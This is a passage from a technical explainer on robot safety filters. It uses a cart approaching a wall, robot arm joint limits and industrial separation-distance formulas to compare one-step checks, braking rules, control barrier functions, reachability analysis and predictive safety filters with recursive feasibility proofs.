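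Delays in sensing and computation have much the same effect. If a command reaches the motors one period late, the relative degree goes up by one and the cart travels another 10 cm before it starts to brake. A late measurement is harder to notice because the check may run exactly as designed on an outdated position. If the reading is 0.1 s old, the check uses a position of 0.90 m when the cart has already reached the wall, so it approves coasting once more.

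Safety rules for robots that work near people include the delay explicitly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. In the mode where the robot may not touch a person at all, their distance must stay above

v_h(T + v/b) + vT + v²/(2b) + C,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v the robot's speed towards the person, T the robot's reaction time, b its deceleration and C an allowance for errors in perception. The third term is the stopping distance. The second is the distance that the robot covers before it reacts, and the first is how far the person walks in the meantime.

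Suppose a person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 s and perception is perfect. The cart travels 0.1 m before it starts braking and 0.25 m while braking, and the person walks 0.6 m in that time. The distance between them must therefore be at least 0.95 m, almost four times the cart's stopping distance alone. When the person is half a metre away, the formula limits the cart to about 0.54 m/s.

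### Limits that conflict in a robot arm

The joints of a robot arm show the cart's problem with more limits at once. Each joint has a range of positions, a highest speed and a highest acceleration, and the arm must respect all of them. Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, begin with the obvious one-step method. For a joint at angle q with speed v and a control period T, it requires the acceleration to be no greater than the smallest of

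a_max, (v_max − v)/T and 2(q_max − q − Tv)/T².

A one-step check can set an upper bound on the robot's acceleration using three limits: the actuator limit, the limit that keeps the next speed within bounds, and the limit that keeps the next position within bounds. Three similar limits give a lower bound. This method has been called unsatisfactory because the upper bound can fall below the lower one, leaving no acceleration that satisfies both.

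One of their examples is a joint that can turn 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to either side, at up to 2 radians per second, with an acceleration of up to 10 radians per second squared. The control period is 0.1 s, deliberately long so that violations show up clearly in plots. Suppose the joint is at 0.3 radians and moving at full speed towards its limit at 0.5. The third expression is 2(0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2)/0.01 = 0, so the one-step method allows any acceleration from −10 to 0. If the policy keeps the joint moving as fast as the method allows, the acceleration is 0. After 0.1 s the joint is at its limit, still moving at 2 radians per second. Staying within the limit would now require an acceleration of −40 or lower, but the actuator can't go below −10. The joint overshoots by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, if nothing physically stops it.

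Only full braking, an acceleration of −10, would have worked among the accelerations the method allowed at 0.3 radians. The joint would then have reached 0.45 radians at half its original speed and stopped at 0.5 radians one period later. The same kind of conflict leaves OptLayer's program without a solution near a joint stop.

A joint's two position limits can also conflict with each other. The controller can change the acceleration only at the start of each period, so if a joint comes to rest at its upper limit just after a period begins, the braking acceleration continues until the period ends and moves the joint backwards. The joint then needs another period to stop. In the example, it would travel 0.1 radians away from the upper limit before stopping. Its range is one radian, so it has enough room, but a joint with a range below 0.1 radians could hit its lower limit while avoiding the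 upper one.

*Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* gives the exact range of accelerations that leave a joint able to stay within its limits. Zanolli and Del Prete later extended the calculation to disturbances. They treat sensor noise, model errors and communication delays as one unknown acceleration of limited size, added to the commanded one. If this disturbance can cancel a third of the joint's braking, the stopping distance from full speed rises from 0.2 to 0.3 radians. They also require the joint to stay within its limits between control steps, because a path that starts and ends inside the kernel can still exceed those limits in between.

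These calculations usually assume a fixed acceleration limit. But the supply voltage restricts what a real motor can do, so a controller may command an acceleration that is impossible at that moment. *VRA* (2026) focuses on this problem. The calculations also treat each joint separately, which fails when the arm can hit itself. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) handles this case by simulating the arm braking to rest from many starting states and labeling a state safe only if the arm never touches itself while braking.

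Obstacles can conflict in the same way as joint limits. A robot may be able to swerve left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid another, but be unable to avoid both. Bekris describes a method that computes the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately and then combines them. This method is fast, but it can classify a state as safe when the two obstacles together make a collision certain.

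### When the failure does not arise

Velocity control removes the problem for fixed obstacles, because a command of zero keeps the cart where it is. The cart can therefore stay at any position in front of the wall, so the viability kernel is the same as the constraint set and a one-step check is always correct. LaValle states the general result that for driftless systems, which stay put when the action is zero, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacles.

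However, the robot must be allowed to stop. LaValle describes a car without a reverse gear in a dead-end alley. It can avoid a collision by standing still for ever, so it is trapped but not technically in an inevitable collision state. An aeroplane that has flown into a cave cannot stop, and it may be certain to crash long before it touches a wall. The race car is more like the aeroplane, because its minimum speed of 0.1 m/s prevents it from stopping.

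Moving obstacles can also trap a robot that has no inertia. In *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Reif and Sharir (1994) study bodies that can change direction instantly but have a maximum speed. For a body on a line, they track the intervals of positions it can reach without a collision. An interval shrinks to nothing when an obstacle at one end moves too fast towards the other end. The body then has nowhere left to go, although it may have been free to move until that moment.

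A robot with inertia can still violate the limit, but the violation may be small. If the model is exact and the cart brakes fully from the moment the check first fails, it overshoots by at most its stopping distance. That distance is 25 cm at 1 m/s but 1 cm at 0.2 m/s, and 2.5 cm at 1 m/s if the motors can brake at 20 m/s². A one-step check may be adequate if the task can tolerate an error of that size, or if a designer has set the limit back by a large enough margin. The ball and the slower ships in Dalal and colleagues' simulations are probably such cases, helped by the simulator's damping.

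For most arms, slowing down is a reliable way to get back into this favourable range. *VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm is strong enough to hold itself up in any position, and a state is viable, then the same position at any lower speed is viable too. The proof uses the original safe motion, run more slowly. At a fraction α of the original speed, the torques for the motion itself are multiplied by α², while those that hold the arm against gravity stay the same. The total therefore always lies between the original torques and the torques for standing still, and the motors can deliver both.

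An arm too weak to hold up its own weight can start from rest, well within all its joint limits, and still sink past one of them. Similarly, once a walking robot has begun to tip over, its fall may be certain well before any part of it breaks a limit.

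## When checking one step ahead is enough

A one-step check can keep a robot within its limits indefinitely if the states it accepts form a control-invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one allowed action keeps the robot in the set, so some action always passes the check. One prediction per control period is enough because the calculation of the set already accounts for later steps.

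The check p ≤ 1 failed because the states it accepts do not form such a set. A better check still predicts one step, but it tests whether the predicted state is in a smaller set that excludes states from which the cart can no longer stop in time. Engineers find such sets in several ways, from leaving a rough margin of distance to searching every state numerically.

A set of states that is safe under one policy can also be used to protect a robot running another. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, where a robot satisfies its constraints now, from the feasible set of a policy, where the robot keeps satisfying them as long as it follows that policy. The cart's own policy has an empty feasible set because it eventually reaches the wall from every starting point. The feasible set of a policy that brakes to a halt and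 then stands still covers nearly all of the viability kernel. A filter can let the cart's own policy control the cart as long as the cart stays in the braking policy's feasible set.

### Fixed margins

The simplest remedy is to add a margin. With a margin of 0.25 m, the next position must be at most 0.75 m, and the cart brakes fully if no action passes the check. A cart moving at 1 m/s first fails this check at 0.75 m or earlier and needs 0.25 m to stop, so it stops at the wall or just before it.

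The stopping distance at 2 m/s is 1 m. With the same margin, the cart would still be moving at about 1.7 m/s when it reached the wall. A margin of 1 m would prevent this, but it would also apply to a cart moving at 0.2 m/s, which needs only 1 cm. One margin for all speeds is therefore either too small for a fast cart or larger than necessary for a slow one.

A margin also doesn't make the accepted states control-invariant. A cart still moving when it reaches 0.75 m overshoots that limit, as it overshot the wall before. The margin works only because the overshoot now falls in free space, so it is sound when something else caps the speed. For a top speed v_max and a deceleration b, the designer can set the margin to v_max²/(2b) and accept the lost space.

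### A braking rule for the cart

The lost space shrinks if the margin depends on the speed. For the cart, define

h = 1 − p − max(v, 0)²/4.

The last term is the stopping distance when braking at 2 m/s², and it is zero when the cart stands still or moves away from the wall. So h is the room that would be left after full braking. The braking rule accepts an action only if h ≥ 0 at the next state.

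Full braking always passes this check, provided that h ≥ 0 now. If the speed is at least 0.2 m/s, an acceleration of -2 m/s² for one period gives

next position = p + 0.1v − 0.01

next velocity = v − 0.2

next h = 1 − p − 0.1v + 0.01 − (v − 0.2)²/4 = 1 − p − v²/4 = h.

The terms in 0.1v and 0.01 cancel, so h does not change. Below 0.2 m/s, the cart ends the period at rest or moving backwards, the squared term disappears, and h rises by (v/2 − 0.1)². If the cart is already moving away from the wall, h rises by at least 0.01. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form a control-invariant set.

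If the cart coasts at 1 m/s, the next value of h is 1 − (p + 0.1) − 0.25 = 0.65 − p. The rule therefore accepts coasting only up to p = 0.65, whereas the plain check accepted it up to 0.90. The remaining 0.35 m covers 0.10 m of travel in the current period and 0.25 m of braking. The table shows a cart that starts at 0.60 m, with a filter that picks the acceptable acceleration nearest to the policy's proposal.

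| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration for the next period (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 1.000 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.795 | 0.905 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 0.876 | 0.705 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0.936 | 0.505 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.305 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.105 | −1.55 |
| 0.7 | 1.000 | −0.050 | |

The cart reverses direction between 0.6 and 0.7 s, about 0.8 mm beyond the wall. The rule doesn't detect this because it tests only the states at the ends of control periods, a problem that Zanolli and Del Prete solved for robot joints. On this cart, the overshoot between steps is always less than 1 mm, so a fixed margin of 1 mm prevents it.

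Apart from these sampling effects, the rule intervenes as late as any safe filter can, because its set is the viability kernel. It therefore leaves no margin if the assumed deceleration is too high. If worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 33 cm to stop from 1 m/s, and a filter that assumes 2 m/s² starts braking about 8 cm too late. A careful designer therefore uses a deceleration that the brakes can deliver even in their worst condition.

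### Stopping distance in industrial safety rules

Factories use the same idea, called speed-and-separation monitoring. The robot may keep moving near a person only while the distance between them exceeds a minimum that grows with the robot's speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the requirements for work near people that ISO/TS 15066 had set out separately.

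If the person stands still and the sensor has no error, the ISO/TS 15066 formula for the minimum distance reduces to vT + v²/(2b), where T is the robot's reaction time. With T = 0.1 s and b = 2 m/s², a cart moving at 1 m/s must stay at least 0.35 m from the person. The same formula, with the control period in place of T, gives the distance at which the cart may no longer coast under the braking rule.

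The full formula also works from the present distance and speeds, without a forecast. If the robot has to stop when it is exactly at the minimum distance, the combined movement of the robot and the person leaves a gap of C, the allowance for errors in perception, by the time the robot comes to rest.

This calculation holds only if the person walks no faster than v_h. If the formula assumes 1 m/s and the person walks at 1.6 m/s, they cover an extra 0.36 m in the 0.6 s that a cart at 1 m/s needs to react and stop. Unless C is larger than that, they touch the cart while it is still moving. The rule is meant to ensure that the robot has stopped before the person reaches it. It cannot prevent contact after that, because the person may keep walking.

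### Control barrier functions

The braking rule lets the cart run at full speed until the last moment and then brakes as hard as the motors allow. A control barrier function can make the robot slow down earlier and more gently. In discrete time, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, define it, h is a function whose non-negative values mark the safe set, and from each state some action u must exist for which

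h(next state) ≥ α·h(current state),

where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. After k steps, h is at least αᵏ times its starting value. It can approach zero but never cross it, so the robot stays in the set.

With α = 0, the condition requires only that the next state has h ≥ 0, which is the braking rule. Cosner and colleagues point out that an ordinary state constraint can take the same form. For example, the faulty check p ≤ 1 is the condition h(next state) ≥ 0 with h = 1 − p, and in software it may differ from the braking rule by a single line. Unlike the braking rule, it does not guarantee that an acceptable action always exists.

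With the braking rule's h, full braking satisfies the condition for every α because it never lowers h. Coasting at 1 m/s lowers h by 0.1 in each period, and the condition allows a drop of at most (1 − α)h. For α = 0.5, the cart can coast while h is at least 0.2, up to p = 0.55 m. For α = 0.8, it must start slowing down at p = 0.25 m. A larger α therefore makes the approach gentler but longer.

The filter once more looks for the nearest acceptable action:

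minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ α·h(x) and the actuator limits.

The first condition may be curved in u, which makes the problem harder to solve than the quadratic program in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. For the cart at 0.70 m and 1 m/s with α = 0, the condition is a² + 22a + 20 ≤ 0, and the largest acceleration that satisfies it is the −0.95 in the table. In *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) extended barrier functions from continuous to discrete time to steer a two-legged robot among moving obstacles. They found that the filter becomes a general nonlinear program, although in some cases it simplifies to one with quadratic constraints. Schoellig and colleagues note that the filter's problem is convex, and therefore much easier to solve reliably, if h(f(x, u)) is concave in u. The cart meets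 this condition.

In continuous time the condition limits the rate at which h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h, with k > 0.

For most robots, the forces enter the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is linear in the action and the filter is a quadratic program. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo's 1940s theorem that a robot stays in a set exactly when h does not fall at the set's boundary. Some later versions for controlled systems required that h never fall anywhere, which would prevent the cart from approaching the wall at all. The modern condition lets h fall inside the set, but more slowly as h nears zero.

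The condition also helps after a disturbance pushes the robot out of the set. If h is −0.02 and α is 0.5, the next value of h must be at least −0.01, so the filter steers the robot back as far as its motors permit. With only one constraint and no actuator limits, Ames and colleagues' filter has a closed-form solution, which is Dalal and colleagues' formula with the missing drift term added.

A digital controller holds each action for a whole period, so an action that meets the continuous-time condition when chosen may violate it before the next action. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that also keep the system in the safe set between actions. Such conditions need a safety margin, but too large a margin can stop a robot from doing its job. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning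 to a new attitude, the paper's conditions let the controller finish tasks that it could not finish under earlier, stricter conditions.

Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further. If they follow a bell curve, arbitrarily large pushes are possible, and Cosner and colleagues note that the robot will eventually leave any bounded set. They therefore bound the probability of leaving within K steps. In the simplest case, h never exceeds some value M, and its expected value at the next step is always at least α times its present value. The bound is then

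probability of leaving ≤ 1 − (h(0)/M)·αᴷ.

For a robot that starts with h = M and takes 100 steps, α = 0.999 gives a bound of about 10%, while α = 0.99 gives 63%. The true probability may be much lower than either figure. A larger α tightens the bound but leaves the controller fewer acceptable actions.

### Barrier functions for robots driven by forces

The braking rule's h came from knowing how the cart brakes. For a more complicated robot, an engineer would rather start from the constraint itself, here h = 1 − p. In continuous time, this h changes at the rate −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so a filter that adjusts the acceleration cannot directly change that rate. This is the relative-degree-two problem again.

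A high-order control barrier function adds a second layer. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, give the general recipe, which for the cart reads

ψ₀ = 1 − p

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + k₁ψ₀ = k₁(1 − p) − v

dψ₁/dt ≥ −k₂ψ₁,

where the designer chooses the positive numbers k₁ and k₂. The requirement ψ₁ ≥ 0 is a speed limit of k₁ times the distance to the wall. Working out the last line gives a limit on the acceleration:

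a ≤ k₁k₂(1 − p) − (k₁ + k₂)v.

The filter can enforce this limit directly. It acts like a spring and a damper between the cart and the wall, so the cart slows in proportion to the remaining distance. The requirement ψ₁ ≥ 0 resembles OptLayer's collision constraint, which lowered a robot arm's permitted approach speed in proportion to its remaining distance.

The recipe does not account for the strength of the motors. When the cart is exactly at its speed limit, v = k₁(1 − p), the last formula becomes a ≤ −k₁v. A cart that can brake at 2 m/s² can meet this condition only if k₁v ≤ 2. With k₁ = 2, a cart moving at 1 m/s must begin to slow down no later than 0.50 m, where it needs its full braking of 2 m/s². With k₁ = 5, it may travel at 1 m/s up to 0.80 m, where the filter requires a deceleration of 5 m/s². The program then has no solution, and even with full braking the cart would reach 1.05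 m. The states that this second function accepts therefore do not form a control-invariant set for motors of this strength.

Choosing a small k₁ avoids the trap but wastes space. With k₁ = 2, the cart must keep 0.50 m from the wall at 1 m/s and 0.25 m at 0.5 m/s, which are two and four times its stopping distances at those speeds. The rule's speed limit is proportional to the distance from the wall, whereas the highest speed from which the cart can stop in time is proportional to the square root of that distance. The braking rule has neither problem because it accounts for the motors' limit, so full braking always satisfies it.

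Garg and colleagues list actuator limits and high relative degree among the main obstacles to finding a valid barrier function. They generalise high-order barrier functions to input-constrained control barrier functions, which account for actuator limits. Ames and colleagues' basic quadratic program assumes no such limits, and if an engineer adds them later, the program may have no solution at some steps.

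Even so, the program may stay solvable throughout a given run. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter on a simplified model of an aircraft's pitch. The filter uses four control surfaces with limited travel to keep the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, below a limit. It changed the pilot controller's command at 1,088 of 2,200 sampling instants, and the program had a solution at every one of them. Without the filter, the aircraft exceeded the limit. The test covered a single manoeuvre on a linear model, so it doesn't establish that a solution exists for every other manoeuvre.

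### Computing the largest safe set

When nobody can guess a good function, a computer can search for the viability kernel. It starts from the constraint set and removes every state from which every action leads outside the set. Some of the remaining states may have lost their last safe successor, so the computer repeats the removal until nothing changes. For the cart at 1 m/s, one pass leaves positions up to 0.91 m. Further passes lower the boundary to 0.84, 0.79, 0.76 and then 0.75 m, where it stays. At 2 m/s, the boundary settles at 0 m after ten passes.

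Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis performs this kind of calculation with a value for every state rather than a yes or no. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes the value as

V(s) = the minimum over all policies of the largest constraint violation along the robot's path from s.

A state belongs to the largest safe set if V(s) ≤ 0. For the cart, the violation at any moment is p − 1, which is negative in front of the wall. The best policy brakes fully, so if the cart is moving towards the wall, the largest violation before it stops is p + v²/4 − 1. This equals −h, so the braking rule derived by hand gives the same safe set as reachability analysis, apart from small sampling effects.

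The method needs a grid over all possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the cart's position and speed give 10,000 grid points. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, which give 10²⁴ points, far more than any computer can store. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reachability yields approximately the largest safe set but requires a great deal of computation. A barrier function is easier to obtain but usually covers only part of that set, and finding one for a nonlinear robot is still difficult. Once either is available, a filter can use it with little computation.

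Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, also compute the safe actions in advance. They count a robot as unsafe once it has passed a "point of no return", after which its dynamics make a constraint violation inevitable. Before training, their method uses model predictive control on a mathematical model to find all combinations of state and action from which the robot can keep satisfying its constraints, which they call the feasible state-action space. While the policy learns, a filter moves each unsafe action it proposes onto this set.

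On the cart, the set would assign a range of accelerations to each position and speed. At 0.70 m and 1 m/s the range runs from −2 to −0.95, and at 0.80 m and 1 m/s it is empty. The controller then needs no planning during operation, which suits fast control loops where solving an optimisation problem at every step would take too long. However, the action adds at least one more dimension to the table, so at 100 values per variable, even the cart's table would have a million entries.

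Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom and report successful exploration and stable learning. Few tests of safety filters for learning policies use physical hardware. But one degree of freedom is the easiest case for a table computed in advance, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a six-joint arm.

One way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate the safe set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a barrier function trained this way in a filter between a ground robot and its planner. The planners were tested in a simulated warehouse with planning steps of 0.1 s. For horizons of up to 20 steps, an ordinary planner with the filter did better than all three planners without it, including one with a learned safety condition on its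 final predicted state. At 30 steps, the planner with the learned condition had the same success rate as the filtered one.

A filter that checks only the present state can therefore make up for a short planning horizon if it has a good set to check against. Part of the advantage may have come from speed, since the filter ran 200 times a second and the planners ran only 20 times. The experiment does not separate the effect of speed from the effect of the set.

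Other researchers train a function to estimate whether the robot will stay safe over the next several steps, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Others search for a safe plan at every step instead of using a stored set.

### Step-level safety in ATACOM

Every filter described so far corrects actions after the policy has chosen them. ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", instead gives the policy a set of actions that all satisfy the constraints. Its developers explain the method in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) by analogy with a point on a sphere. If the point's velocity is always tangent to the sphere, the point never leaves the surface. ATACOM treats the states that satisfy the constraints as such a surface and lets the policy choose only among directions along it.

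A limit such as p ≤ 1 defines a region rather than a surface, so ATACOM adds a variable for the distance left to the limit, and the position p and this distance always add up to 1. The added variable is called a slack variable, although here it does not permit any violation. The policy can then raise p only by reducing the distance left.

The analogy with the sphere is exact only in continuous time. A point on a circle of radius 1 m that moves 0.1 m along the tangent ends up 5 mm outside the circle, and after ten such moves it is about 5 cm outside. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface. In simulated air hockey, both a planar robot and a model of a Kuka arm learned good policies quickly with few violations. The developers say violations can't be zero with a digital controller but can be made arbitrarily small.

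They also state that ATACOM ensures safety at each step but not over the long term. The reason they give is other moving bodies, rather than inertia as with the cart. The method handles joint limits and fixed obstacles well because these depend only on variables that the robot controls, but it doesn't control how other bodies move. In their example, an animal that avoids each predator at every step can still end up surrounded by the group, much like Reif and Sharir's body between two closing obstacles.

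In such a case, a one-step check is enough only if the robot can escape from every state in the check's safe set, however the others move. Speed-and-separation monitoring meets this condition by assuming a pessimistic walking speed for one person and requiring only that the robot be at rest before contact. Standing still doesn't protect a prey animal, so its safe set depends on how all the predators might move together.

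## How a predictive safety filter works

A one-step check needs a large control-invariant set, which is hard to compute for most robots. Small ones are easy to find but can be too restrictive. For example, a filter that kept the cart inside the set of resting states would never let it move. A predictive safety filter uses a small set but lets the robot leave it as long as the robot can get back. At every control step, the filter searches for a plan of several actions that respects every limit and ends in the small set, with a first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed.

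In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed a predictive safety filter for reinforcement learning. They suggest that, in a car, it could overrule either a learning algorithm or a student driver. The filter only has to keep the machine within its limits, which is generally easier than performing the task well.

### The optimisation problem

Let x(i) be the predicted state i steps from now, u(i) the action planned for that step and N the prediction horizon. The filter solves

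minimise ‖u(0) − u_policy‖² over u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1)

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the robot's present state.
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for every i from 0 to N−1.
- x(i) meets the state constraints and u(i) the actuator limits for every i from 0 to N−1.
- x(N) lies in the terminal set.

The terminal set is normally a control-invariant set inside the state constraints. It comes with a terminal controller, a simple rule that keeps the robot in the set. The filter sends u(0) to the motors and solves the problem again one control period later.

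Only the first action, u(0), appears in the objective. The later actions form a backup plan, which shows that the robot can still reach safety after u(0). The filter passes the policy's proposed action unchanged if a safe plan can begin with it. Ordinary model predictive control uses the same kind of prediction, but it also chooses the later actions to perform the task well.

The filter's safe set consists of all states from which this problem has a solution. Designers don't have to compute that set in advance, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as shifting effort from design to operation. A small terminal set is enough because planning extends the region from which the robot can reach it. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. This problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve reliably, if the dynamics are linear and the constraint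 sets are flat-sided. Nonlinear dynamics usually make it non-convex, so a solver may take longer or miss a plan that exists.

### The cart with a six-step plan

For the cart, the terminal set can be all states at rest with p ≤ 1, and the terminal controller commands zero acceleration. To keep the numbers simple, plans here may slow the cart but not reverse it. The table shows a run with horizon N = 6 in which the cart starts at 0.60 m. At each step, the filter applies the first acceleration of the plan in the last column.

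| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Planned accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | −1, −2, −2, −2, −2, −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.795 | 0.9 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −1, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.7 | −2, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.935 | 0.5 | −2, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.3 | −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.995 | 0.1 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
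| 0.7 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

At 0.60 m the cart may coast, because it could still brake to a stop at 0.95 m. At 0.70 m, if the cart coasted, it could not stop before 1.05 m, so the filter picks the nearest acceleration that still allows a stop at the wall. This is almost the same as the −0.95 that the braking rule required at this point. The two differ slightly because the plan must bring the cart to rest exactly at the end of a control period.

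The designer of this filter needed only the equations of motion, the limits and the terminal set, and did not have to work out a stopping distance. This matters little for a cart, whose stopping distance is v²/4, but nobody can write down such a formula for an arm with six joints.

The horizon limits the cart's speed. If the cart coasts now, N−1 actions remain to stop it, and each can reduce its speed by at most 0.2 m/s. The filter therefore allows coasting only up to

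v = 0.2(N − 1) m/s.

The cart can travel at its preferred 1 m/s with N = 6, but only at 0.8 m/s with N = 5 and 0.2 m/s with N = 2, even when the wall is a hundred metres away. A short horizon slows the cart but does not make it unsafe. Without the terminal condition, a short horizon can let the cart hit the wall.

### Why a safe plan always remains

In the table, each plan from 0.2 s onwards is the previous plan with its first action removed and a zero added at the end. The proof of recursive feasibility uses the same construction. Recursive feasibility means that if the filter has a plan now, it will have one at every later step.

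Suppose the filter has found a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that ends in the terminal state x(N). It applies u(0), and if the model is exact, the robot arrives at x(1). The filter now needs another plan of N actions. It can keep u(1) to u(N−1) and append the terminal controller's action at x(N).

This new plan meets every condition. The kept actions take the robot through the same states as before, x(2) to x(N). The old plan satisfied the constraints up to x(N−1), and x(N) satisfies them because the terminal set lies inside the state constraints. The appended action respects the actuator limits and keeps the robot in the terminal set. The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step.

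The proof doesn't depend on what the policy proposes, so a safe plan remains even if the policy proposes the most dangerous available action at every step. If the solver fails to find a better plan in time, the filter can apply the shifted plan's first action.

This argument relies on the robot arriving exactly at x(1), as the model predicts, so worn brakes can still take the cart past the wall, as they can with the braking rule. A filter can allow for errors of limited size by tightening the constraints along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that any amount of tightening can absorb model errors up to some bound. If the error stays below that bound with a given probability, the robot stays within its limits at all times with at least that probability. The theorem doesn't give a practical value for the bound, and they suggest estimating it by simulation.

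A learned model may be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others, so Wabersich and Zeilinger add a condition that keeps the plan where the model is reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar proof for neural-network models. The proof requires a cap on the model's uncertainty at the end of the plan and a terminal set that remains invariant despite prediction errors.

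The proof also holds only if a first plan exists. With N = 4, a cart already moving at 1 m/s has no such plan, even in open space, because four actions can slow it by only 0.8 m/s. A cart that starts from rest with the same filter never has this problem, because the filter keeps its speed at or below 0.6 m/s.

### What the filter does when it finds no new plan

The last assumption in the proof is that the terminal set is invariant. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter does without it. Their terminal controller must keep the robot within its constraints forever once the robot has reached the terminal set, but the robot may leave the set again. The shifted plan may then end outside the terminal set, so the filter can fail to find a full-length plan even with a perfect model. Their algorithm handles this as follows:

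1. At every control step, look for a plan of N steps. If there is one, apply its first action.
2. If there is none, solve the same problem with a horizon of N − j, where j is the number of steps since the last full-length plan. Apply the first action of the solution.
3. If j has reached N, let the terminal controller choose the action.

The shorter problem always has a solution, because the unused part of the last full-length plan still leads to the terminal set. The horizon shrinks by one step with each failure, and after N failures in a row the robot has reached the terminal set. Since the filter tries the full horizon first at every step, the policy can influence the robot's actions again as soon as a full-length plan exists. When the model has errors, the algorithm is the same but the constraints are tighter.

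Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging down to standing upright. The angle is 0 degrees at the bottom and 180 at the top. It had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so the pendulum could overshoot the top by only 5 degrees. The motor could deliver up to 0.6 newton metres of torque, but holding the pendulum horizontal takes about 0.74, so the motor could not lift it directly to the top.

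The terminal set contained all states within 30 degrees of the bottom at no more than 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switched the motor off. This set is not invariant, because a pendulum released at 30 degrees exceeds the speed limit within a tenth of a second. The pendulum remains safe because it never swings much further than 30 degrees to either side. The control period was 0.05 s and the horizon was 20 steps, or one second, so the filter let the pendulum approach the top only while it could find a plan to bring the pendulum back down within that time.

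The filter began with a model based on a little data from near the bottom, which was updated after each 70-step attempt. The policy applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and learned when to switch. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without having violated any limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method violated the limits.

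The pendulum has only two state variables, and the paper shows a single learning run. Wabersich and Zeilinger also chose the amount of tightening by simulation rather than deriving it from the theorem. The test therefore shows that the method can work with a model learned during operation, but it provides little evidence of how often the method would fail on a real machine.

### Choosing a terminal set

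A robot that can stop and stay stopped has an obvious terminal set, the states in which it is at rest. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) considers only backup plans that end in a complete stop, and extends each with an action that holds the robot still. Arms and wheeled robots can do this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) lists other resting states, such as a quadcopter hovering, a walking robot standing upright and a swimming robot treading water. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but its plans could end in a holding circle with enough free space around it.

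A robot at rest is safe only if nothing moves into it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore recommends using states at rest as the terminal set only when the surroundings are static. When obstacles can move, the terminal set depends on where they are and how they may move, so the robot has to construct it during operation.

A larger terminal set shortens the horizon a robot needs. In *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026), a simulated wheeled robot near a round obstacle may end its plan while still moving, as long as its distance to the obstacle is at least its stopping distance. If the cart used the braking rule's safe set as its terminal set, a horizon of one step would be enough at any speed, and the predictive filter would become the braking rule. A designer can therefore either improve the terminal set or use a longer horizon.

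For more complicated machines, engineers often build the terminal set around a steady state, such as a car driving along the centre of its lane. They approximate the dynamics there with linear equations and design a linear controller for them. Then they look for the largest ellipsoid of states in which that controller respects every limit, check it against the nonlinear model, and shrink it until it passes. The resulting set can be very small, but the filter can also operate from states outside it, as long as it can plan a safe path into the set within the planning horizon.

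### Stopping a robot that has to balance

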